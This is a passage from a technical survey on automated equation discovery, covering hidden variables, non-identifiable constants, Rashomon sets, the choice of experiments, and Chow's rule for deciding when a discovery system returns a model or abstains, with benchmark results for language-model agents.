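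Repeats also limit how well any function of x can fit. JMP's manual page *Lack of Fit Report* (2021) describes this limit as the highest possible R², where R² is the share of the variance that a model explains. In the 20 separate runs with z, no function of x can explain more than about 92% of the variance. A model that explains 99% must be using something other than x, such as the run number.

### Data without exact repeats

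Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates* points out that repeats become harder to get as the number of predictors grows. Data collected for other purposes may contain none, but an analyst can then compare near-repeats. If two values of x differ by 0.01, the term 2x changes by only 0.02, so a gap of 2 in y still points to something else.

However, near-repeats become rarer as the number of inputs grows. Among 1,000 readings scattered evenly over the ranges of three inputs, about 3,400 pairs differ by less than a tenth of the range on every input. With ten inputs, the expected number of such pairs is 0.03.

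In recordings over time, the equivalent sign is a pair of crossing trajectories. If the measured variables determine their own rates of change, the same values must always lead to the same motion. But a pendulum passes through an angle of 0.1 radians moving left and later passes through the same angle moving right. No equation of the form dθ/dt = f(θ) can describe both, so at least one more variable is needed, in this case the velocity. In the tank, the same two population sizes might be followed by growth when the hidden resources are plentiful and by decline when they have run out.

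A program looks for crossings by finding moments when all the measured variables nearly match and comparing their rates of change. The rates are usually noisier than the readings. If a sensor with noise of 0.01 takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, a rate calculated from the readings just before and after a moment has noise of about 0.07, and the difference between two such rates has noise of 0.1. A disagreement no larger than this can come from noise alone, so it isn't evidence of a missing variable.

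A law that changes over time also produces crossings, and so does an outside influence such as a change in the nutrient feed. With three or more variables, the paths seldom come close to one another, so the absence of crossings is weak evidence that no variable is missing.

Sometimes past readings can stand in for the hidden variable. Two successive angles give the pendulum's velocity, so a program should try adding earlier readings to the inputs. This doesn't work for z in the example, because z is unrelated to anything in the record. The search can then at best find an average law, or what *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) calls an "effective or projected dynamics".

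### Trying to learn the residuals

Another approach is to train a flexible model, such as a neural network, to predict the residuals from the measured inputs. If the original model lacks a term in those inputs, the network should learn it and reduce the error on held-out data. If the error stays well above the noise however much data the network is trained on, a missing variable becomes more likely.

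*Discrepancy Modeling Framework* (Ebers, Steele and Kutz, 2023) uses learned corrections of this kind to repair models. The method corrects the equation if the physics is incomplete, and corrects the equation's output if the law is right but the measurements have a systematic error. It assumes that the sensors record the full state of the system.

*ALDER* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes equations and a selector looks for experiments for which the equations predict different results. A separate program checks each equation on data that the language model cannot access. If no equation passes within the budget, ALDER returns no model.

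Cao and colleagues used simulated systems with a known library of six terms. They left the library complete, removed a smooth term, removed a term that acts only near contact between objects, or hid a variable that matters only in part of the range. They fitted the equation, then trained one neural network to predict its residuals and another to determine where to apply the correction. The table gives the error outside the training range as a share of the variance.

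| What the model lacked | Equation alone | Equation with learned correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| A smooth term | 0.217 | 0.0145 |
| A contact term | 0.0485 | 0.0185 |
| A variable | 0.108 | 0.168 |

The correction removed over 90% of the error when the smooth term was missing, because that term depends on measured inputs. When the variable was hidden, the correction made predictions worse. The corrected error varied widely across the 20 datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.114, so it is less certain that the correction increased the error than that it failed to reduce it. The test conditions also lay outside the training range, where a network can fail for other reasons. Anyone using this method for diagnosis should therefore check the error on held-out data from within that range.

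The residuals still showed where the equation with the hidden variable was wrong. A score based on them ranked points inside the affected region above points outside it 99.7% of the time, so a system can sometimes locate an error that it cannot correct.

ALDER's checks accepted the equation for all 20 datasets with nothing missing and rejected it for all 60 others. The faults in those 60 were large, so this is weak evidence of how the checks handle borderline cases. In a harder test with 80 simulated drawers and doors, the researchers replaced direct force readings with estimates from the motion and the robot's commands, and the checks rejected every model. When they kept the force readings but added 10% noise, the checks accepted 42.5% of the models. The typical prediction error of those models was 0.0012 of the joint's range, only slightly higher than the 0.0009 with clean readings.

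### Causal-discovery algorithms

Some algorithms try to establish which variables influence which without fitting an equation. FCI (Fast Causal Inference), which Peter Spirtes and colleagues developed in the 1990s, allows for unmeasured common causes. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables are statistically independent, either overall or among cases with the same values of some other measured variables. Finally, it marks the remaining links with whatever it can infer about their direction.

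- A → B means that A influences B, though an unmeasured cause may also affect both.
- A ↔ B means that neither influences the other and that they share an unmeasured cause.
- A circle at the end of a link means that the data do not settle that end. In A o→ B, B does not influence A, but A may influence B, or an unmeasured cause may affect both.

Suppose an experimenter feeds two populations, a and b, separate foods in independently chosen amounts. The populations don't affect each other, but both respond to an unmeasured temperature, so they rise and fall together. More food for a increases a but leaves b unchanged. If a influenced b, b would change too. Likewise, more food for b leaves a unchanged, so FCI draws a ↔ b.

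The sardine and anchovy catches show why this notation is useful. O'Brien notes that some researchers attribute the correlation between the two species to a third variable. SINDy cannot express that explanation. It can only include or omit an anchovy term in the sardine equation, and in O'Brien's example it included one.

FCI depends on many independence tests, which are unreliable with little data, and it assumes that effects don't exactly cancel. With only two variables, it leaves circles at both ends of the link. It also cannot detect z in y = 2x + z, because z affects only one measured variable and so is not a common cause. The test with repeats can detect z, so the two methods complement each other.

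Knowing which variables interact is also not enough to predict a system. In a network of twelve variables from *Unsatz*, GPT 6 Astra and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash both found all sixteen true links. GPT's nonlinear equations passed with an error of 0.094, just under the limit of 0.1, while DeepSeek's linear equations had an error of 0.97.

### A hidden variable that leaves no trace

All these methods fail if the missing variable moves exactly with a measured one. Suppose one valve controls both the measured variable x and the missing variable z, so that z = x throughout the training data. The law y = 2x + z then looks like y = 3x. Repeated measurements agree, the residuals have no pattern, and the equation fits held-out data from the same equipment. If someone later fixes z at 0 and sets x to 5, the equation predicts y = 15, but the true value is 10.

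The test may detect z if the link between z and x is slightly looser. If z has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 with x, the part of z that varies independently of x has a standard deviation of 0.14. With 20 separate runs at five settings, the chi-squared statistic for the repeats would be about 45, well above the limit of 25. With a correlation of 0.999, the statistic would be about 18, and the test would usually miss z.

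The remedy is to break the link between x and z by setting x at random and leaving z alone. The experimenter will then find a slope of 2 instead of 3. Cao and colleagues did something similar with two measured variables in their drawer and door tasks. Friction opposes the direction of motion, but a drawer normally moves the way the robot pulls it, so an equation could wrongly use the direction of the pull. They made experiments available in which the drawer was still moving one way when the robot next pulled it the other way, which exposed equations with this mistake. When experiments are impossible, data from another place or period may break the link, but nobody can be sure in advance.

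### Recovering a hidden quantity

A search can sometimes identify a missing variable as well as detect that one is missing. Palma Banos, Kress and colleagues (2025), in *Stoichiometrically-informed symbolic regression for extracting chemical reaction mechanisms from data*, simulated a chain of reactions in which substance A turns into B, B into C, and C into D. They withheld the measurements of B and ran an evolutionary search over possible sets of reactions. The best mechanism using only A, C and D fitted poorly. When the search could add one unmeasured substance, the error on the measured ones fell about 100,000-fold and the search recovered the true chain. It also recovered the chain when they withheld C or D instead.

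This was a favourable case, because few hidden variables can be calculated so completely from the measured ones. Each reaction turns one molecule into one other, so the total stays constant. If the mixture starts as pure A, then after about three hours a quarter of it is B, and the three measured substances add up to only 75% of the original amount. The shortfall always equals the amount of B. Palma Banos and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

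Adding a hidden substance also makes a mechanism more flexible. The method did not yet take the number of substances into account when choosing among mechanisms. This omission hardly matters when the error falls 100,000-fold, but a twofold improvement might come from the added flexibility alone.

Language-model agents do much worse at investigating deterministic systems that change over time when they have to find hidden quantities. In *Unsatz*, excluding networks, agents solved 71% of their investigations of these systems when nothing was hidden (96 of 135), 23% when at least one quantity was hidden (43 of 189), and 12% when two or three were hidden (14 of 117).

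Ji and colleagues tested how much of the difference in these figures is due to hidden variables. They took 18 of the systems with hidden quantities, recorded every hidden quantity on an extra channel, and gave the systems to four agents again. The agents solved 17 of 72 investigations (24%), compared with 8 (11%) when the quantities were hidden. The same agents had solved 45 of 60 investigations (75%) of systems with nothing hidden. Recording the quantities therefore closed only about a fifth of the gap. Most of the gap came from other differences between the systems, such as harder equations.

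Agents that knew how many quantities were hidden did no better. They could find out the number by requesting the exact value of each hidden quantity at a given moment, because a request for one that did not exist returned nothing. Across nine agents and the same 18 systems, 8 of the 69 final models with the right number of hidden quantities passed, as did 11 of the other 93 investigations, or about 12% of each group. A system that correctly concludes that a variable is missing may still be unable to model it.

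### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. Some astronomers wondered whether the law changed at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope in Berlin at the position Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune within one degree of it.

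Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit. Its closest point to the Sun moves around the Sun by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's law predicts. In 1859, Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers spent decades searching for a planet there, which they called Vulcan. Several reported seeing it, but no sighting was confirmed. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the 43 arcseconds without any new body. Ebers and colleagues cite this discrepancy as an example of missing physics.

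Residuals from one orbit could not have shown whether an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus or Mercury. An astronomer can adjust the mass and orbit of a hypothetical planet until the residuals disappear, and this works about as well for Mercury as for Uranus. Observers found Neptune where the calculation for Uranus had placed it, but they never found Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's motion. A change to the law of gravity can also fit one orbit and still be wrong. In 1894, Asaph Hall showed that gravity would produce Mercury's extra motion if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, but later calculations of the Moon's orbit ruled this out.

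*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a version of this problem in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, some of which contain invisible particles. The agent releases test particles and observes their paths without being told whether anything is hidden, so an unexpected deflection could come from a strange force or an unseen source. To pass, it must predict new paths to within 10% and explain the physics correctly. The strongest of eleven models passed about half the worlds and consistently failed those with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or extra dimensions. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

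Even an exact formula may not determine what a theory is missing. *AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes an incomplete theory and a formula that does not follow from it, and looks for an extra equation that would make the formula follow. In one example, the theory contains x² = ay², where y is unmeasured, and the data give b²x² = az². The missing equation could be z = by, z = −by or a = 0, and measurements of x, z, a and b cannot distinguish the first two. The program returns a set of candidates, or reports that no single extra equation would explain the formula.

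## Reporting several models when the data cannot choose between them

AI Noether's candidates z = by and z = −by fit the measurements equally well, so reporting only one would be a guess. Models or constants are non-identifiable if the available data cannot distinguish them. A system can report such models together and state what they have in common, which is more useful than returning nothing and more accurate than choosing one.

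### Constants and forms that the data cannot determine

When a battery charges a capacitor through a resistor, the charge x follows

dx/dt = (E − x/C)/R,

where E is the battery's voltage, C the capacitance and R the resistance. The curve depends only on E/R and on the product RC. If someone doubles E and R and halves C, neither combination changes, and the charge follows exactly the same curve. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, prove that recordings of the charge cannot separate the three constants, whatever the starting charge and however long the recording. A system should therefore report E/R and RC and leave the separate values open. An ohmmeter would settle the matter, because once R is known the two combinations give E and C.

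The form of an equation can also be non-identifiable. *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the law dx/dt = x + 0.1x³. When x is small, the cubic term is tiny, so the law is close to dx/dt = x. The table shows the solutions of both equations starting from x = 0.1.

| Time | x under dx/dt = x + 0.1x³ | x under dx/dt = x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.739 |
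| 3 | 2.60 | 2.01 |
| 3.4 | 9.33 | 3.00 |

If the recording stops at time 1, a sensor with an error of 0.01 cannot distinguish the true equation from the linear one. Shortly after time 3.45, the true solution has gone to infinity, while the linear one is still near 3. Abhyankar and colleagues gave several programs data from the low range of x, and most returned roughly linear equations with negligible error. More data of the same kind would help here if it covered a wider range, because at x = 3 the true equation predicts a growth rate of 5.7 and the linear one predicts 3.

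### The Rashomon set

In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, witnesses give contradictory accounts of one crime. Statisticians use the name for a collection of models that explain the same data about equally well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) defines the Rashomon set as every model f in a class F whose error L is within a chosen margin ε of the best:

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε }.

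For equations, L can be the description length. A margin of 3 nats then keeps every formula that is at least about 1/20 as probable as the best one.

The variety of the set matters more than its size. Near-copies of a formula add nothing, but formulas of different forms may disagree badly under new conditions. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in science, notes that the set can shrink if the analyst changes the class of models. The set also cannot include any model that the search is unable to express.

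As noise increases, more models enter the set. For example, a system might have 100 readings of a law whose values have a variance of 1, and a rival formula that captures 90% of that variance and takes 5 fewer nats to state. If the noise has standard deviation s, the rival needs 50 ln(1 + 0.1/s²) more nats to encode the data because its residuals are larger. At s = 0.5 the difference is 16.8 nats, so the true law leads by 11.8 nats overall, or odds of more than 100,000 to 1. At s = 1 the difference is 4.8 nats and the two formulas are practically tied.

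A search can no longer identify the true law once noise makes another formula's description as short, so near that noise level at least one other formula must have a description almost as short as the true law's. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo add that at low noise all the near-best formulas resemble the true law, whereas near that level they describe the same data in conflicting ways. They think real datasets are usually near that level.

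A large set of models that fit the data about equally well can help with prediction. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that such a set tends to contain models that are simple as well as accurate. This is less helpful when the goal is to find the mechanism, because a simple and accurate model can still have the wrong mechanism, as dx/dt = x did in the example from *LLM-ACES*.

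### How SymLang looks for ambiguity

SymLang, the program in *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations*, tries to detect such cases automatically. A language model proposes 2,000 forms for the equation, and a numerical routine fits the constants in each. The program then takes four steps.

1. **Weigh the equations.** An equation's score S is its misfit (the negative log-likelihood) plus λ times the number of bits needed to state it. Each constant costs about 23 bits. The equation's weight is proportional to e^(−S).
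2. **Check the constants.** The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the fit worsens as the constants move away from their best values. If its smallest eigenvalue is below 0.0001, the constants can move in some direction with almost no effect on the fit, as in the charging circuit, and the program flags the problem.
3. **Refit on resampled data.** The program builds 200 new datasets from randomly drawn blocks of successive readings, each ten time steps long. It refits the constants on every dataset and ranks the equations again.
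4. **Flag unstable equations.** An equation's stability is the share of the 200 datasets in which it keeps its original rank. If this is below 0.7, or if any constant varies across the refits by more than half its average, the program flags the equation and multiplies its weight by the square of its stability. An equation that keeps first place in 120 of the 200 datasets has a stability of 0.6, so its weight falls to 36% of what it was.

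If some of the system's variables are unmeasured, SymLang can search for an equation that uses only the observed ones and label it an "effective law". The label is a useful warning that the equation may not show the mechanism. But such an equation can also describe the observed behaviour badly. For example, a pendulum passes through each angle equally fast in both directions, so the best equation in the angle alone is dθ/dt = 0, which describes a pendulum that never moves.

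Misfit is in nats and length is in bits, so a true description length requires λ = ln 2, or about 0.69. SymLang instead picks λ by cross-validation from values between 0.01 and 5, so the weights are not quite probabilities.

The stability check can also pass a wrong equation, because it reranks the equations on the list without repeating the search, and all the resampled data come from the original range. With noisy data from small x, the program would probably report the wrong equation dx/dt = x as stable. That equation would rank first on nearly all 200 datasets because the cubic term never improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for its length.

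### Checking SymLang's results

SymLang's developers tested it on 133 simulated systems. When they hid half of each system's variables, the program flagged 91.3% of the non-identifiable systems as ambiguous. They do not report how often it flagged identifiable systems, or how they determined which systems were identifiable. Without the false-flag rate, the 91.3% is weak evidence that a flagged system is non-identifiable, because a program that flagged every system would score 100%. If half the systems were non-identifiable, a false-flag rate of 5% would make 95% of the flags correct, but a rate of 50% would make only 65% correct.

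One of the paper's own examples looks like a false flag. SymLang gave weights of about 49% and 48% to these two expressions:

A sin(ωt + φ) and A₁ sin(ωt) + A₂ cos(ωt).

If A₁ = A cos φ and A₂ = A sin φ, the two expressions are the same function. The developers acknowledge this equivalence but still count the flag as a success. The data had already determined the function, and no experiment could separate the two expressions. SymLang removes duplicates that differ only in the order or grouping of sums and products, so it misses this pair. A better check would fit each expression to the other's predictions over a wide range of inputs and merge the two if both fits are exact.

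The paper is wrong to say that PySR, like the other programs in its comparison, returns a single equation. PySR prints the best equation it has found at each level of complexity. In one of their comparison methods, Abhyankar and colleagues used this list as a committee whose disagreements determined the next experiment. The list is still not a Rashomon set, because if two different equations of the same size fit equally well, the user sees only one.

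### Using disagreement to widen error bands

Even without such faults, weights can hide ambiguity. Cham, Tama and Wang (2026), in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, kept up to 24 equations for each of 109 simulated problems and weighted them by BIC. The median effective number of equations was 1.00, measured as 1/Σw², which is 2 for two equal weights and 1 if one equation has all the weight.

Differences in BIC grow with the amount of data, so with 3,200 readings a tiny difference in fit can give one equation nearly all the weight. That difference is measured only within the range of the data, so it provides little evidence about which equation will hold outside it.

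Cham and colleagues therefore made the weights more even, so that about eight equations had substantial weight. They made the prediction intervals wider where these equations disagreed more, then used held-out readings to set the overall scale, aiming for intervals that would contain 90% of new values. On test data beyond the training range, intervals of constant width contained at least 88% of the values for 58 of the 109 problems, and the new intervals did so for 100. The same change raised the count for Ensemble-SINDy from 28 to 68. No theorem guarantees these results outside the training range, and the method needs at least one equation that disagrees with the others where their predictions are wrong.

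### Choosing the next experiment

When the equations make different predictions, an experiment can show which are wrong. LLM-ACES runs such experiments on systems that change over time. In each round, a language model proposes up to three sets of mathematical operations, such as powers or sines, and PySR finds an equation using each set. The program then simulates the equations from various starting conditions and runs the real experiment from the one where their predictions differ most. If two predictions are a distance d apart, at least one must be wrong by d/2 or more, whatever the experiment shows.

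LLM-ACES recovered the true form of 26 of 30 simulated systems, compared with 23 when Abhyankar and colleagues chose the starting conditions at random. A difference of three could easily be chance, although the random version also had larger median errors in every group of systems. The method's developers point out that one implausible or numerically unstable equation can dominate the disagreement and waste the experiment.

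For the charging circuit, the models' predictions are too similar to choose between them. Shetty and Braga-Neto simulated two versions with different constants but the same E/R and RC, and the curves agreed to within 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ from every starting charge they tried. Their program, LLM-IDEA, is designed to detect this before it runs any experiments.

The program first computes how much each prediction changes when each constant changes slightly, and arranges the results in a matrix. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent combinations of constants that the data determine. The charging circuit has three constants but the rank is 2, so the data leave one combination undetermined. The program then checks whether any experiment on its permitted list would give results that depend on that combination, and returns one of three verdicts.

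| Verdict | What to do next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The data determine all the constants | Keep searching for a better equation | 60 of 62 systems in a standard benchmark |
| Another permitted experiment would determine them | Run that experiment | A harvested population, which needs a different starting size |
| No permitted experiment can determine them | Change the kind of experiment, or report only the combinations | The charging circuit |

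An oral drug gives another example of the third verdict. Its concentration in the blood depends on F/V, where F is the fraction that the body absorbs and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. An F of 0.6 with a V of 30 litres therefore gives the same curve as an F of 0.3 with a V of 15 litres. Taking blood samples four times as often, or for three days instead of one, did not raise the rank. Adding an intravenous dose, as pharmacologists already do, raised it because F is 1 by definition for that dose.

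The first verdict means only that the data determine the constants of the current equation, which may still be wrong. The check also tests only small changes in the constants, so it misses the second solution for the swallowed drug, where swapping the absorption and elimination rates and rescaling F gives an identical curve.

Once the constants are identifiable, there are better guides than disagreement for measuring them precisely. On the same benchmark, Shetty and Braga-Neto got a median error of 0.0016 by choosing the experiment with the smallest expected variance in the constants, 0.0028 by following disagreement, and 0.0088 by choosing at random. The comparison somewhat favours the first rule, because that rule minimises nearly the same quantity that they measured.

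### A benchmark that graded an impossible distinction

Shetty and Braga-Neto also applied their analysis to the 11 public worlds of DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark by Wiemann and colleagues in which agents must both predict motion and explain it. In two of the worlds, the force comes from a mathematical object called a fractional Laplacian, with a parameter α. For the particles in the simulation, this is exactly the same as a force proportional to

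1/r^(3 − 2α),

where r is the distance. With α = 0.5, for example, it is an ordinary inverse-square force. The grading instructions reserve the top marks for an answer that names the fractional operator instead of a power law, but no experiment open to the agent can distinguish them.

The published results cover 13 language models. In these two worlds, models predicted the motion accurately in 15 cases, and their explanations fell short in all 15. In the five worlds where the benchmark's default experiment could settle every graded claim, explanations fell short in 5 of the 9 cases with accurate predictions (p = 0.012 for the difference from these two worlds). In three other worlds, where some claims needed a different permitted experiment, they fell short in 14 of 22 such cases.

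The logical point is sound, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Eleven of the 15 cases come from one world whose grading instructions contain a separate error. The instructions describe a force that weakens more slowly than usual, but the simulated force weakens faster, so an agent could have lost marks for describing it correctly. The other world contributes only four cases. All four failed, compared with 5 failures in 9 comparison cases (p = 0.18).

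Low scores do not show that a question is unanswerable. Agents also did badly in a world with invisible particles, but this was because they were not good enough. The audit found that permitted experiments could determine how many particles there were and how strongly they acted.

### When all the candidates agree and are wrong

*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) tested what happens when every leading equation has the same fault. Two language-model agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, had to find a law with three inputs. The output declined smoothly with the second input, x₂, except for a narrow peak covering 7% of x₂'s range. The peak rose 31 standard deviations of the noise above the smooth curve, and all four starting measurements lay outside it. Each agent then had 12 rounds of two new measurements each and saw its equations ranked by BIC.

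Without a measurement inside the peak, the extra constants needed to model it only worsen BIC, so smooth curves ranked highest. These curves differed slightly near x₂ = 0 and hardly at all across the unmeasured gap. In one trial, the top three equations agreed to within 0.75 standard deviations throughout the peak region but were all badly wrong there, so prediction intervals based on their disagreement would have been narrow despite the large errors.

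| Method of choosing measurements | Trials that measured inside the peak (of 32) | Trials solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 | 7 |
| Random values of x₂ | About 26 expected | Not applicable |
| Midpoint of the widest gap in x₂ | 32 | Not applicable |

GPT-6.1-Sol followed the disagreement between its equations more closely than Claude did in all 31 trials that allowed a comparison. Cang concludes that this is why it missed the peak. This is plausible, but the agents differ in other ways, and Cang did not test the same agent with two rules for choosing measurements. Both agents also preferred whole numbers. Claude reached 19 of the 23 peaks that contained a whole number and none of the 9 that lay between whole numbers. The last two methods in the table fit no equations, so their results show only how easy the peak was to find, and the midpoint method benefited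 from prior knowledge of which input mattered.

Claude measured at least one value of x₂ inside the peak in each of 32 trials, some of them from an additional set. It solved all 10 trials in which it measured three or more values there, 1 of the 5 with two, and none of the 17 with one. Cang recommends spreading early measurements across the widest gaps, then concentrating on anything unexpected.

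Following this advice takes more measurements as the number of inputs grows. To be 95% sure of hitting a feature that covers 7% of one input's range, a system needs 42 random measurements, while 15 evenly spaced ones are certain to hit it. If the feature is equally narrow in three inputs, a grid with the same spacing takes 15³ = 3,375 measurements. An agent with 24 measurements can rule out a feature of this width along one input, but not one that is this narrow in all three.

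## Deciding whether to return a model or abstain

No set of checks removes all doubt about a model, so a system needs a rule for how much doubt is acceptable. The rule depends on how useful a correct model would be, how much harm a wrong one would do, and what happens if the system returns nothing.

### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule in 1957 and 1970, for programs that could refuse to classify an input. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstention scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, returning it gains on average

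p − (1 − p)L.

This is greater than zero when

p > L/(1 + L).

If a wrong model does four times as much harm as a right one does good, L is 4, and the system should answer only when p is above 0.8. With L at 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with L at 19 it is 0.95.

Statisticians usually assign a loss of 1 to an error, c to a refusal and 0 to a right answer, which makes the threshold 1 − c. This is the same rule with c = 1/(1 + L), so a c of 0.2 corresponds to an L of 4. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that a program need not know p exactly. If c is 0.2, for example, the program should answer when p is 0.88 and also when p is 0.96, since both are above 0.8. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), c can differ from case to case, which would suit a laboratory where a refusal delays some projects more than others.

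Abstention is seldom worth exactly nothing. If it is worth a points, the threshold becomes (L + a)/(1 + L). If L is 4 and the laboratory already has a formula half as valuable as a correct new one, a is 0.5 and the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If doing nothing is harmful, as it can be in an epidemic, a might be −1, which would lower the threshold to 0.6.

The rule also has to define a "right" model as one that is good enough for a stated use. A forecaster might need an error below 5% under the conditions ahead, and a biologist might need the correct list of interacting species. The definition has to be tied to a use because no model is right in every respect. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) quotes George Box's remark that "all models are wrong", and by that standard p would always be zero.

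### Why the probability is hard to estimate for a whole model

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the program knows p exactly, which is impossible in practice. A program that makes many single predictions can at least learn from its past errors. For *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026), Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues collected the errors of thousands of past forecasts, including 26,126 from one set of monthly series. They trained a second program to predict, from the recent shape of a series, how large the next error would be compared with that series' other errors. The rank correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.71 to 0.90 on later data from the same collections, and lower on collections the second program had not seen.

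A discovery system has no comparable record. It produces one model per dataset, and when the data come from the real world, nobody may find out for years whether that model was right.

Bayesian model probabilities, like differences in BIC, only compare the candidates with one another, so they can't show whether any of them is good enough to return. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) explains that they can strongly favour one of two equally bad models. Suppose one model gives a coin a 20% chance of heads, the other gives it 80%, and the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. In 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten about 37% of the time. The odds then favour one of these equally bad models by at least 4¹⁰ (about a million) to one.

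Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same overconfidence in published work. A well-known study of nine versions of a macroeconomic model had given one version a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and recalculated the probabilities. In 35% of the resampled datasets, one version had a probability above 0.99, but it was not always the same version, and five different versions reached that level in at least one dataset. Their analysis of linear regression shows that such overconfidence is likely when the models approximate the data in very different ways, are flexible in different ways, or underestimate the noise. Equations from a symbolic search often differ in form, so their probabilities are likely to be overconfident too.

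Running the whole system on simulated problems with known answers gives a better estimate of p. Suppose the system returned a model with a similar score on 200 of these problems, and 170 of the models were right. The estimate of p is then 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.89, so even 200 problems are not quite enough to establish that p is above 0.8. The estimate applies to the real problem only if the simulated problems resemble it.

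A system's probabilities must separate good models from bad ones as well as be accurate. A system that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% for every model is perfectly calibrated, but with L at 4 it must abstain on every problem. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that this is why calibration alone cannot correct a bad ranking.

If the ranking is good, however, a team can set the cut-off without estimating p for each model. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's result that the slope of the curve relating errors to refusals equals the rejection threshold. The team sorts the simulated results by confidence and refuses the least confident first. With L at 4, it should continue as long as every ten further refusals remove more than two wrong models. At exactly two, the 8 points saved by refusing wrong models equal the 8 points lost by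 refusing correct ones.

The confidence score should draw on evidence beyond the score that the search maximised, such as null runs, residual checks and repeated measurements. *Removable Defects* (2026) cites a proof that when a predictor is restricted in the functions it can use, the best rule for refusing is generally not a threshold on its own confidence. A discovery system's library restricts it in this way.

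### Scoring systems that can abstain

Suppose two systems run the same search on 100 problems, and the search could find a right answer to each. System A returns a model for every problem, and 60 are right. System B returns only its 50 highest-confidence models, and 45 are right. With L at 4, A scores 60 − 4 × 40 = −100, and B scores 45 − 4 × 5 = +25. Plain accuracy, the share of all problems answered correctly, ranks A higher, at 60% to B's 45%.

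| Loss for a wrong model (L) | Score of A | Score of B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45 | A |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | B |
| 4 | −100 | 25 | B |
| 10 | −340 | −5 | Never answer |

A is better only if L is below 0.43, and B is worth using for L up to 9. A team can therefore choose B even if it doesn't know whether the loss from a wrong model is two or eight times the gain from a right one.

Four measures describe what B did.

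- **Coverage** is the share of problems on which the system returned a model, here 50%.
- **Error among answered problems**, which statisticians call selective risk, is 5 out of 50, or 10%.
- **Missed failures** are wrong models that the system returned when it should have abstained. B has 5 and A has 40.
- **Needless abstentions** are right models that the system found but withheld. The search found 60 right models and B returned 45, so it has 15.

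B's other 35 abstentions were justified, because the search had found only a wrong model. The system should record the candidate it would have returned even when it abstains, because testers need that candidate to count needless abstentions.

Coverage and selective risk should be considered together, since a system can reach a very low error by answering only the easiest problems. Researchers often summarise the trade-off by averaging the selective risk over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that this average gives too much weight to the most confident errors. Suppose a system ranks ten models by confidence and one is wrong. The average is 0.29 if the wrong model ranks first and 0.19 if it ranks second, so moving the error down one place reduces the average by a third. The paper proposes dividing the number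 of wrong answers by the total number of problems, including those the system refused, which gives averages of 0.10 and 0.09 for the same two rankings.

### Why a test needs unsolvable problems

Suppose the test also includes 100 problems for which the systems can't find a correct model, because the outcome is noise, the library lacks a necessary term, or nobody measured an important variable. System C does as well as B on the solvable problems, but it returns a model for 60 of the unsolvable ones, while B returns a model for 10.

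| Result on all 200 problems | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right models returned | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Coverage | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| Error among answered problems | 70% | 25% | 59% |
| Missed failures | 140 | 15 | 65 |
| Needless abstentions | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Score with L at 4 | −500 | −15 | −215 |

A test with only solvable problems cannot distinguish B from C. It can show whether a system detects a failed search, but not whether it detects that there was nothing to find. A perfect system would never abstain on such a test, so every abstention looks like a weakness. Benchmarks of equation recovery, such as *ERBench* (2026), use problems whose true formulas are known. They test search well, but they need a second set of problems, with nothing to find, to test abstention.

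Whether B is worth using also depends on the proportion of unsolvable problems. It scores +25 on every 100 solvable problems and loses 4 points for every ten unsolvable ones, so it scores better than always abstaining only if there are fewer than about 62 unsolvable problems for every 100 solvable ones. Nobody knows the proportion in real use, so testers should report scores for the two groups separately and let readers apply their own estimate.

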